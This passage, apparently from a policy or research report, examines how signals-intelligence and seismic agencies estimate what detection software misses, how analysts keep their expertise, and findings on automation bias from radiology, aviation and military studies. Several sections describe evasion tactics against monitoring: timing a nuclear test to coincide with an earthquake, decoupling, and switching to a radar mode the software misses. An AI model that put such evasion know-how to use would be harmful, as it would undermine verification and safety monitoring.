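An earlier study shows why the 250 had to be chosen at random. In *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011), an analyst reviewed 40 of 71 candidates, starting with those recorded by the most stations, and confirmed 37 (93%). That rate is weak evidence of how many of the remaining, weaker candidates were real.

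Seismologists can also estimate misses without reviewing anything, because the number of earthquakes (N) rises predictably as magnitude (m) falls:

log₁₀ N = A − b × m

Graham and Le Bras found b to be about 1.33, so each drop of one magnitude should increase the number of events about 21-fold. The bulletin matches this prediction down to about magnitude 3.9 but lists too few events below that. Many of the missing events were too faint for three stations to record. Signals intelligence has no such law for plots or couriers, though a few transmitters operate on a regular pattern. If a coastal radar operates every day and the software reports nothing from it for a week, the software has probably missed something.

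### Sampling what nobody flagged

The simplest method for an intelligence agency is to draw unflagged items at random and have analysts examine them as if they were flagged. If a share q of the unflagged items is real, a sample of n items has a 95% chance of containing at least one when:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.95, or roughly n = 3/q

If one unflagged item in 10,000 is real, the sample needs about 30,000 items. The sample must be much larger if one in 10,000 is the base rate of the whole stream, because the software has flagged most of the real events. With the earlier miss rate of 20% and false alarm rate of 5%, the software would flag 80 real events in every million items and miss 20, so only about one unflagged item in 47,500 would be real.

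The table assumes six minutes per item and the earlier team of 20 analysts, each with six hours a day. Its last row assumes the 1% of unflagged items closest to the threshold contain half the misses.

| Items sampled | Share that is real | Sample for a 95% chance of one real event | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged, rate as given | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 25 |
| Unflagged, after software took out 80% of real events | 1 in 47,500 | 142,000 | 119 |
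| Unflagged, just below the threshold | 1 in 950 | 2,850 | 2.4 |

A single event is a poor basis for an estimate. To find about ten events, analysts would have to examine 475,000 random items, which would take more than a year and leave no time to review flags. Even then, the true number could plausibly be half the estimate or almost twice it.

A small sample with no real events is even less informative. If analysts check 1,000 items and find no real events, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%. That would mean about 2,850 misses per million items, compared with 80 events found.

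Analysts' mistakes add to the problem. If they wrongly accept 5% of harmless items as real events, as in the cyber defence simulation, a sample of 142,000 would produce about 7,100 apparent misses, of which about three would be real. A second analyst would have to check them all, preferably against an independent source.

So the agency has to aim its sampling at the places where misses are likely, as Bobrov and colleagues did when they used templates to narrow 44 days of recordings to 2,763 candidates. Because some items then have a better chance of selection than others, each confirmed miss has to count in proportion:

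estimated misses = sum of 1 / (chance that the item entered the sample), over all confirmed misses

Suppose analysts examine one in three of the items just below the threshold and one in 100 of the rest. That takes about 12,600 checks per million items, or ten or eleven working days. If they find three misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, they would estimate nine misses in total. Finding one more among the low-scoring items would raise the estimate to 109. Even if they find none there, those items could still contain up to about 300 misses. Sampling near the threshold therefore finds misses with relatively few checks, but it can't show that few remain elsewhere. Some software does give real events low scores, as the alert-ranking model did when it pushed attacks towards the bottom of its queue.

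Another drawback of sampling phone calls is that analysts would listen to thousands of people whom nobody suspects. An agency can sample far more radar pulses, because doing so doesn't intrude on anyone.

### A second detector, and a search outward

A second detector can find misses and also help to count them. If the two detectors fail independently, then:

total real events = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

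Suppose one detector finds 80 confirmed events and a second finds 60, with 48 in common. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100, so the first has missed 20 events, and eight have escaped both. If the detectors tend to find the same easy events, the overlap might instead be 57. The estimated total then falls to 84, and the first detector appears to miss only 5%. Using similar detectors can therefore lead analysts to underestimate how many events each one misses. A radar detector that relies on measured pulse lengths needs to be paired with one that uses the shape of the raw signal, and a search for words in calls needs to be paired with one that uses calling patterns.

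Searching outward from confirmed events usually takes the least effort per miss found. NSA's analysts do a form of it when they look up everyone in contact with a seed. For radar, an agency could use a confirmed recording as a template, as the seismologists did. The method finds only events that resemble or connect to known ones. Kitov notes that a template works for events within a few kilometres of the original when the station is near, and within tens of kilometres when it is far away. Similarly, a contact search won't find a target who has never contacted a known suspect.

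All these methods need the raw data. The data centre keeps about 30 years of it, but within minutes or hours NSA's filters discard anything that matches no discriminant. An agency that wants to know what its filters miss has to set aside a random sample before deletion, with strict limits on who may open it and for how long.

### Where earthquakes are a poor guide

Nobody tries to hide an earthquake, and another network's records often confirm one that the centre in Vienna missed. Earthquakes are also far more common than the explosions the centre exists to find. Its network detected all six tests that North Korea declared, as CTBTO (2026) pointed out in a statement on 6 February, but six tests are too few to establish a miss rate, and the 17% figure describes mostly natural events.

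A country that wanted to hide a test could time it to coincide with an earthquake. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025) measured how well this might work by adding explosion signals to recordings of earthquakes. A detector that caught a buried explosion of 1.7 tons 97% of the time in ordinary noise caught it only 37% of the time during an earthquake. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) says the earthquake had to occur within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the explosion. It also notes that radioactive traces could still reveal the test. Bobrov and colleagues had already warned that someone could easily design an evasion around the aftershocks their centre missed.

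Later data may settle little about a suspected event, as a dispute over 22 June 2020 shows. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test that day, with a magnitude of about 2.75 (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). One of them said China had used "decoupling", which weakens the seismic signal of an underground blast, according to NDTV's *How A 2020 Tremor Through Central Asia Unmasked China's Nuclear Secrets*. The usual method is to set off the explosion in a large cavity. China denied the test (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

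On 17 February, CTBTO executive secretary Robert Floyd said the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). They were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the size at which the network can identify events consistent with a nuclear test, and the data alone could not establish their cause. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in satellite images either.

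Kitov searched the network's recordings of the region again for 21 to 23 June, using 76 past events as templates. The reviewed bulletin listed one event for those days, and the search produced 30 candidates. Twenty fell within the same nine hours of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst has reviewed the candidates, and Kitov does not identify any as an explosion.

An opponent can also make a correctly measured miss rate useless by changing how it transmits. Suppose software misses 5% of a radar's signals in its ordinary mode and 80% in a rare mode that accounts for one signal in 20. The overall miss rate is about 9%. If the radar's operators learn of the weakness and start using only the rare mode, the miss rate rises to 80%, even though the software hasn't changed. The agency therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of signal, and should sample most heavily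 the kinds an opponent would choose, even if they have been rare so far.

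## What operator expertise adds and how it is kept

Software trained on a radar's ordinary mode may miss a rare mode until engineers retrain it. An analyst who has followed that radar for years may notice the change on the first day, because the ships that normally use it have sailed but it seems silent. Agencies count on this kind of knowledge to catch the software's mistakes, but analysts acquire much of it through the routine work that the software takes over.

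### What an expert notices

A flag means only that a signal resembles something the software looks for. In the earlier example of the rare air-defence radar, an expert might recognise an unsteady interval between pulses as the sign of a worn transmitter on a particular patrol boat. A linguist who knows the speakers on a phone call might realise that "Thursday" is an old family joke.

Missing signals are harder for software to detect, because a system that scores signals has nothing to score when none arrives. Someone who knows that a coastal battery tests its radar every morning will ask why it didn't today. Engineers can write a rule for this, but only after somebody has noticed the habit. An expert may also realise that a signal is outside what the model was trained on, for instance when the software has matched a new radar to the nearest type in its library.

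In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong asked six experienced analysts in British defence intelligence to describe one memorable task from start to finish. One analyst recalled going through reports and thinking "that's ok, that's unusual, that's slightly different". The same analyst compared the job to that of a family doctor, who either finds nothing wrong or sees something different and investigates it. This analyst also said that only people who know which databases to search realise that more information exists. Another described removing facts that belonged to "a different jigsaw". A third said nobody can research everything, and that knowing when to stop comes with time.

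The analysts drew on experience at every stage, from noticing that something needed attention to defending the conclusion. But each interview lasted only 30 to 45 minutes, the analysts' fields ranged from cyber threats to terrorist groups, and the researchers had no novices for comparison. The interviews therefore show where experts believe their experience matters, but not how much more often they are right than novices.

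The earlier example of 1,000 flags for the rare radar shows how much expertise could matter. Good analysts confirmed 45 real radars and wrongly accepted 5% of the false flags, or about 48. A novice who recognised the real radars equally well but wrongly accepted 20% of the false flags would confirm 190 false ones. Only about one in five of the novice's confirmed findings would be right, compared with about half of the good analysts'.

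Long service doesn't always produce this kind of skill. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it can become reliable where the work has regular patterns and people get enough feedback to learn them. Radar analysis often meets both conditions, since transmitters behave regularly and a sighting of the ship carrying one can confirm or correct the analyst's identification. Analysts who interpret conversations seldom find out whether they were right. A veteran's recognition of an accent therefore deserves more trust than their certainty about what a caller was planning.

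### The French Navy's "golden ears"

The head of CIRA, a French naval centre in Toulon, has given unusually concrete figures on how software changes an expert's work. The centre analyses underwater sound recorded by submarines, ships and aircraft. Its sensors are passive, meaning they only listen, so they don't give away the listener's position. The navy nicknames its acoustic analysts "golden ears".

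Part of an analyst's skill is arithmetic. A five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces ten beats a second from the blades and two from the shaft. An analyst who can pick out both rhythms divides the faster by the slower to get the number of blades, and can estimate the ship's speed if its type is known. The analyst has to recognise other sounds, such as a pump starting up or a wrench falling in a hold, without calculation.

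The centre used to work on recordings of about five minutes, each aimed at a particular threat, but now receives recordings that cover 40 days. Its head, Vincent Magnan, described the change in a 2024 presentation reported by Defense News. In the early 2000s, a sonar operator could hear about 20 kilometres and followed ten contacts at once. By 2020, operators could hear more than 200 kilometres and followed about a hundred contacts. The centre's data grew from 1 terabyte in 2020 to around 10 in 2024, and Magnan expected 100 or more by 2030.

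Since 2021, CIRA has worked with Preligens, a French company. Military intelligence already used the company's software on satellite images. The software filters out the ordinary part of a recording and passes the rest to the analysts. According to Magnan, it could already tell pleasure boats from commercial vessels and work out propeller speed, number of blades and type of propulsion.

In the one comparison he gave, two analysts needed more than 40 working days to go through 12 days of sound recorded off Toulon. The software extracted the useful signals in four to five hours, and the human analysis that followed took five to six days. These two counts of days may not be measured in the same way. If they are, the software saved 34 or 35 days out of 40, or about 85% to 88%. If both analysts worked all 40 days and only one worked the five or six, the saving was about 93%. If 40 days was the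 pair's combined total and both worked the later days, it was 70% to 75%.

If the figures are accurate, a 40-day recording would once have taken the pair at least 133 working days and would now take them 17 to 20. That is a seven- or eightfold reduction, but Magnan expects the data to grow tenfold by 2030. If listening time grows as fast as the data, analysts will then have more work than they had in 2024 without the software. Listening time may grow more slowly, since newer sensors can produce more data for each hour of sound.

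Magnan gave no miss rate. He called the discarded part of the signal "almost useless", but an analyst who listened for 40 days could in principle hear everything in the recording. Now, if the software mistakes a faint submarine for background noise, nobody hears it. The centre could estimate how much is missed by having the two analysts listen in full to one randomly chosen day in every 12. At the old pace this would add a little over three working days, bringing the total to less than ten, and the centre would keep more than three-quarters of the time saved.

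The navy planned to try the software aboard submarines by the end of 2024 and to deploy it in 2025. In January 2025 Bertrand Rondepierre, who runs the defence ministry's AI agency, told a parliamentary committee that putting algorithms into a submarine or aircraft required AI companies, the main defence contractors and the state to work together. He offered to return to the subject in a few months, when the first concrete cases would be finished (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). Theatrum Belli's later article *Dix ruptures technologiques pour préparer la marine française* mentions that the software had been tested on submarines, but it cites no source for this and still describes the benefits as yet to come.

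Another French system, ALSEAMAR's AI software Auris, was in operation with the country's forces by November 2026, according to Daily Euronaval's *Sonusia* (2026). ALSEAMAR's *French Navy Orders Initial Acoustic Data Acquisition Capability* (2025) had announced an order for five underwater gliders that use Auris to process sound on board. Whether the Toulon software entered service on schedule remains unconfirmed.

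The US Navy tried an AI-powered sonar from Lockheed Martin during a multinational exercise in the Pacific (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). A Lockheed engineer said it "performed better than expected" for initial identification (Fabey, *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*), but that is hard to interpret without knowing what the company expected.

French sailors will probably hear less raw sound as such systems spread. The French Navy's *Stratégie d'Intelligence Artificielle pour la Guerre Navale* (2025) describes people's current role as checking that partly automated processes run normally and that the data are accurate. Between 2030 and 2035, people are to move to supervising machines reliable enough to keep working independently. These supervisors will seldom have to step in, and when they do, the machine will probably be wrong in an unfamiliar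 way.

### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

Some of the clearest measurements come from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

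| Readers | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was correct, so those cases alone would not show the value of experience. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were right 46% of the time, more than twice as often as the novices. That figure is rough because the group had only five readers, each given 12 wrong suggestions. The moderately experienced readers did little better than the novices, which suggests that resistance to wrong advice takes many years to develop.

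Analysts might be less swayed by the system than these radiologists were, because analysts know that most flags are false, while the radiologists had just seen the system get ten out of ten cases right. Analysts who work from a summary or transcript that is usually right are in a position closer to that of the radiologists.

Later work casts doubt on seniority as a guide. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Neither years of experience, specialisation nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted how much AI assistance would help or harm a given radiologist. This result is compatible with Dratsch's, because Yu and Moehring's team measured the overall effect of a real system's good and bad advice, while Dratsch isolated the effect of bad advice. An agency that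 wants to know which analysts will notice a wrong flag would still do better to test them than to rely on their years of service.

### Does constant assistance erode skill?

In a longer version of the interview study, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues argue that useful software could weaken analysts' expertise. Analysts learn what is normal in their field by reading reports every day. If software extracted the names and connections from those reports into a database, nobody would have to read them any more. Analysts would save hours, but they would gradually lose the sense of normality that lets them notice something odd, judge what a customer will care about and see what is missing. The argument is plausible, and the researchers propose displays that would keep analysts familiar with the background, but they did not measure whether this loss occurs.

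Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tried to measure a loss of skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths during an examination of the bowel, and doctors then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners can't account for the drop.

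It may have other causes. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software over those months, and patients and working conditions could have changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so hurried doctors may have found less. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose skill within three months.

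The AI-assisted examinations are a further reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the software arrived. In trials, such software has usually raised detection. Either the doctors' own skill had fallen too far for the software to make up for it, or something else had lowered detection in examinations both with and without AI. The second explanation seems at least as likely. The study is a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how large that loss is.

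The experience of airline pilots, who have worked with automation for much longer than analysts, may indicate which skills fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with reduced automation. Their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who let their thoughts wander while the automation flew tended to do worse.

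If signals work follows the same pattern, an analyst who returns to raw recordings after a year of reviewing flags will still recognize the sound of a familiar propeller, but will find it harder to keep track of everything else in the area and to notice when the equipment has failed. This is a guess, because flying and listening are different skills.

The doctors and pilots had all learned their jobs before these tests. A recruit who joins an agency after it has automated the routine work may never acquire the skill, and neither study can show how serious that is. An analyst who receives only flagged events is also worse off than the Polish doctors, who looked at the whole bowel whether or not the software marked anything, because the analyst never sees the unflagged events.

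### Practice on unfiltered signals

The obvious way to maintain analysts' expertise is to give them regular work without the software. French submarine crews have time for this because two crews take turns on each boat. According to Thales' *The Sonar Operator*, crews rehearse pursuits and torpedo attacks on full-scale platforms ashore, and only those who requalify before each deployment can sail. Thales, which makes sonar equipment, doesn't report the results of the training.

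Signals analysts seldom have such a gap between deployments, so their managers would have to create one. A gap of half a day every fortnight would take 5% of an analyst's working time, so the team of 20 in the earlier example would review 1,140 flagged events a day instead of 1,200.

Trainers have to hide known signals among the ordinary items in the exercise and tell the analysts afterwards which they missed. Real signals are too rare among unflagged items to practise on. In the earlier stream, only about one unflagged item in 47,500 was real, so an analyst who checked 60 random items a day would need more than three years of working days to find one. The pilot study gives this method some indirect support, but direct evidence from signals intelligence is lacking, and nobody knows how many hours of the exercise are enough.

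### Rotation and apprenticeship

Rotation can preserve or destroy expertise. An agency that moves analysts to a new target every two years loses what they know about the old target's equipment and habits. It can avoid this by moving them between the machine's queue and the raw signals of the same target, or by lending them for a time to the people who build the software. Rondepierre told the French parliamentary committee that about 30 members of the armed forces, roughly a tenth of the AI agency's staff, should be working there by the end of 2026. They come from operational posts and stay two to three years. Some of the agency's engineers have also spent time aboard the *Forbin*, a French frigate. These arrangements are sensible, but no published evidence shows that either makes anyone better at rejecting wrong flags.

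Automation makes apprenticeship harder because it removes the easy cases first. Junior analysts used to learn on hundreds of ordinary radars before seeing a strange one. If software handles the ordinary radars, they start with the strange ones and have nothing to compare them with. An agency can reserve some routine cases for beginners, have them reach a judgement before they see the software's label, and have a senior analyst go over the differences with them. This looks wasteful in the short term because the software would have handled the cases faster.

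Drawing on interviews, Hepenstal and colleagues trace much of the analysts' expertise to reading reports, working with customers and defending conclusions before colleagues. One analyst described appointing a devil's advocate and reviewing any statement its writer couldn't justify. The researchers suggest that software could help beginners too, for example by showing lines of inquiry even where it has no data, so they learn which questions to ask. All of this depends on having senior analysts to learn from, and agencies can lose them quickly, as Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly did when it cut its Arabic specialists.

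### Training on the model's failures

Experiments offer more support for showing analysts where their own software goes wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others. The training reduced careless acceptance but did not eliminate it. The experiment was small and took place in a laboratory soon after the training.

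General instruction about AI is easier to arrange. The French Navy's strategy would add it to the training for every naval speciality, along with online courses. Such courses may be useful, but people who take them can still be misled by wrong advice from AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received sound advice from a language model on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. Because every doctor had taken the training, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

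Analysts need training on the specific mistakes their software makes, not just a warning that models make mistakes. A trainer might play 30 recordings in which the software confused the rare air-defence radar with two ordinary ones, along with ten in which it was right, until the analyst can hear the difference. The recordings would come from the agency's records of rejected flags, and the collection would need renewing after every model update.

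### Authority to reject a flag or raise a warning

An expert's ability to recognise false alarms is of little use if the agency's procedures make them hard to reject. American rules require that intelligence staff be able to reject AI findings, but if accepting a flag takes one click and rejecting it takes a 20-minute written justification, a tired analyst will accept more flags.

Raising a warning about something the software did not flag is harder still, because the queue has no item to attach it to. One of the British analysts described the job as being a "gatekeeper" who recognises what nobody has seen before and tells senior people what it implies. To do this, an analyst needs a way to open a case without a flag, and a named person who must answer it. Arguments for this rest on historical cases rather than experiments. In the Gulf of Tonkin, for example, officials in Washington set aside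 the doubts of the commander on the scene.

Experts also reject real events, so the agency should record each rejection and unprompted warning, along with the analyst's reasons, and review these judgments when better evidence arrives. Over a few years, the record could show which analysts are worth listening to when they disagree with the machine, and on which kinds of signal.

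## How analysts come to rely too much or too little on the machine

An analyst who has the skill and authority to reject a flag may still accept a wrong one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The same analyst can do both in one shift, by forwarding a machine summary of a call without playing the recording and then dismissing a true alarm because the last thirty were false.

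### Following a wrong instruction

Much of the early research took place in flight simulators. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared how pilots handled an engine emergency with two electronic checklists and with the traditional paper one. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), when an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, 75% of the pilots did so, even though other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With the traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

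Cockpits have changed greatly since 1992, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The explanation is more relevant today. Mosier, Palmer and Degani suggested that a crew has less reason to look at the aircraft's own instruments if a checklist displays the state of the aircraft. A machine transcript can likewise give an analyst less reason to listen to the recording, even when it is one click away.

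*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a more detailed test with 80 students. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. This group knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. One student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

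On average, these students estimated that the aid's instructions were correct 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Excessive trust therefore can't fully explain why they obeyed it. Many were probably too busy with the joystick to look at the gauges.

Jovchevski and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of automation bias that produce the same mistake. In the weak kind, a person follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence, as when an analyst never plays the recording. In the strong kind, the person sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. An analyst with this bias might play the recording, hear a different name from the one in the transcript, and conclude that the software must be right. Making the recording easier to play would help only the analyst who had not listened.

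Asking analysts afterwards what they looked at won't reliably show which kind of mistake they made. In a later simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that were never there. An agency that wants to know whether an analyst listened to a call should log when the recording was playing.

### Failing to look where there is no flag

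On six other occasions in Skitka's test, the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups had the same gauges and map, so the students with the aid had apparently learned to wait for its announcements.

The aid still raised overall scores, from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100, because its prompts were right for the other 88 events. The averages imply that each right prompt added about 0.13 correct responses and each wrong or missing one subtracted about 0.52. At those rates, the aid would have lowered overall scores if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events instead of 12%. Students might have relied less on an aid that failed that often, so the true break-even point could be higher.

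A sonar operator who can hear the raw sound while the software marks contacts is in much the same position as the students. But more vigilance would not much help an analyst who receives only flagged events.

Experience may make this problem worse. Jovchevski and his co-authors note that in the later simulator study, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not announced. The most experienced of the radiologists described earlier, however, were the best at resisting wrong advice. These findings are compatible because an expert can disagree with a wrong suggestion, but a missing alarm offers nothing to disagree with. A pilot may also have learned over thousands of flights to assume that nothing is wrong when no alarm sounds.

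### Checking less as the machine improves

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. They describe a paradox, also found in earlier reviews, that people trust a more accurate system more and so check it less. People also check less when checking is difficult. In signals intelligence, checking a three-line summary may mean listening to a 40-minute call in a language the analyst knows poorly.

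An invented example shows how much of an improvement this can cancel out. Software transcribes 1,000 calls and gets an important word wrong in 100 of them. Analysts check nine in ten transcripts against the recordings and correct every error they find, so ten errors get through. A better version makes only ten errors on the same calls. If analysts respond by checking only one transcript in ten, nine errors get through, almost as many as before.

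The analysts in this example have a reason to check less. With the old software, they found an error in every tenth transcript they checked, but with the new software they would have to check 100 to find one, which takes ten hours at six minutes each. Checking less may be right for routine calls. It becomes dangerous when analysts do the same with the one call that could lead to a raid, or when the target changes dialect and the software becomes less accurate without anyone noticing.

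### Anchoring on a label or a story

Checking does not fully protect an analyst from anchoring on a machine's first answer, and the effect can spread through an organisation. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 30 incidents in which American intelligence professionals gained or lost trust in an AI tool. In one, a team needed a month or longer to work out an answer that the tool gave at once. By then, others had "already latched on to the AI output", and they found the team's answer, a range, less satisfying than a single number. Some of them then had to tell their bosses that they had been wrong.

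Language models can anchor analysts before anything has been labeled. Suppose an analyst asks a model what could explain three unusual calls, and it lists four explanations. The analyst weighs them carefully and picks the best. If the true explanation is one the model didn't list, a reviewer who checks the analyst's reasoning will find nothing wrong with it. The analyst may also consult the model about each new piece of evidence, so the model influences the inquiry repeatedly.

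Colleagues influence one another in the same way, but they usually disagree, and a junior analyst learns from the argument. If a whole team consults one model, everyone may overlook the same explanation. Keeping the prompts with the record of the judgement would at least let a reviewer see what the analyst asked and which explanations came from the model. It is not known how often this kind of anchoring leads to wrong intelligence reports.

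### Assuming that someone else checked

Adding a second person may not prevent over-reliance on automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions.

A second reader can add little protection if each reader relaxes because of the other. If one reader overlooks 10% of errors and a second, equally careful reader works independently, only 1% get past both. But if each relaxes and overlooks 30%, then 9% get past both, almost as many as one careful reader would miss alone.

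The assumption can also pass along a chain of people who never meet. A linguist corrects only the names in a transcript, assuming the analyst will listen to the call. The analyst sees that a linguist has worked on the transcript and doesn't listen. The official who reads the report assumes both listened. One of the people Dorton interviewed could not tell whether an AI tool had missed an event or a person had disregarded its flag. A record of who checked which part, and how, would have settled this.

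### Dismissing true alarms

When most flags are false, an analyst who rejects them all will usually be right. In the earlier example of the rare air-defence radar, 5% of flags were right, so an analyst who closed every one unopened would be correct 95% of the time. Doubting such a flag is reasonable, but rejecting it unchecked is not, because even a flag that is probably wrong can be worth opening.

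Long gaps between real events make this hard to remember. In the SKYNET example with 100 couriers, the better model was right about one flag in 90. An analyst who spent half an hour on each phone and worked six hours a day would see only false alarms for seven or eight working days, on average, between real couriers.

The way analysts learn of their mistakes also pushes them toward rejecting flagged events. If they report a false alarm, someone will often discover it and complain, but if they dismiss a real event, they may never find out. An analyst who learns only from the mistakes that come to light will gradually reject more events, and will appear to be improving because they report fewer false alarms.

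Distrust can also lead people to reject correct information in an emergency. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own, which was wrong.

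### How one failure destroys trust

Dorton and Harper, in *Trustable AI*, report an incident aboard an American aircraft carrier on exercises off Virginia. While the watch supervisor was briefly away, a junior sailor reported a dangerous aircraft to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence. The officer nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising that such an aircraft could not be there. The software was working as designed, but the sailor did not know that it labelled each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out.

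The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and the entire section. They needed nearly half the deployment to regain it, and the sailor became afraid to make firm calls. The designers had chosen a threshold that gave many false alarms but missed very few threats. That can be a sensible choice, but only if everyone who receives the label knows about it. The label meant only that this could still be a threat, but the sailor reported it as a definite one.

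The incident comes from interviews about trust in AI among people who had worked in or with naval intelligence. Of the nine naval stories, four were about gaining trust and five about losing it. All five losses involved trouble understanding the software, and three also involved errors or false alarms. One signals intelligence collector kept using a tool despite its errors, relying on it to point out signals that a person might have missed but not to classify them. Because participants chose memorable incidents and described them from memory, the stories can suggest causes of distrust but can't show how common each one is.

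Losing trust after one failure can be reasonable, depending on when the failure happens. Suppose an analyst thinks a new tool is equally likely to be wrong 2% of the time or 20% of the time. If its first output is wrong, the odds become 10 to 1 that its error rate is 20%. If it first fails on its fiftieth output, the odds are about 2,000 to 1 that its error rate is 2%. People often react strongly in both cases. Romeo and Conti note that a first failure can erode trust significantly, and Jovchevski and his co-authors cite research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperformed human judgement.

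An analyst needs to know about the 49 successes to make the calculation. Successes are easy to forget, and in signals intelligence many remain unconfirmed. An agency could therefore show analysts the tool's past record whenever it reports a failure.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to change an answer

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on AI in a military task with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

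People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's suggestions. Those with a moderate background did so after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, a short course on AI could make analysts rely on it more without making them better at judging it.

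The figure for the most knowledgeable group is uncertain because few participants scored near the top. On an index of AI background that ran from 0 to 0.86, about three-quarters scored below 0.31, and only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer can also be correct, as when a participant had misidentified the aircraft and then received correct advice. The curve therefore shows how willing participants were to follow advice, and only part of that willingness is automation bias.

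Participants who were better at the task also changed their answers less often. Those who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice changed their answer after 18% of the AI's suggestions, compared with more than 25% among those who had got every one wrong. Skill at recognising radars may therefore protect analysts somewhat from being swayed by the AI, in a way that knowledge of AI does not.

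### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

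| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Participant followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Study counted correct advice as rejected | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

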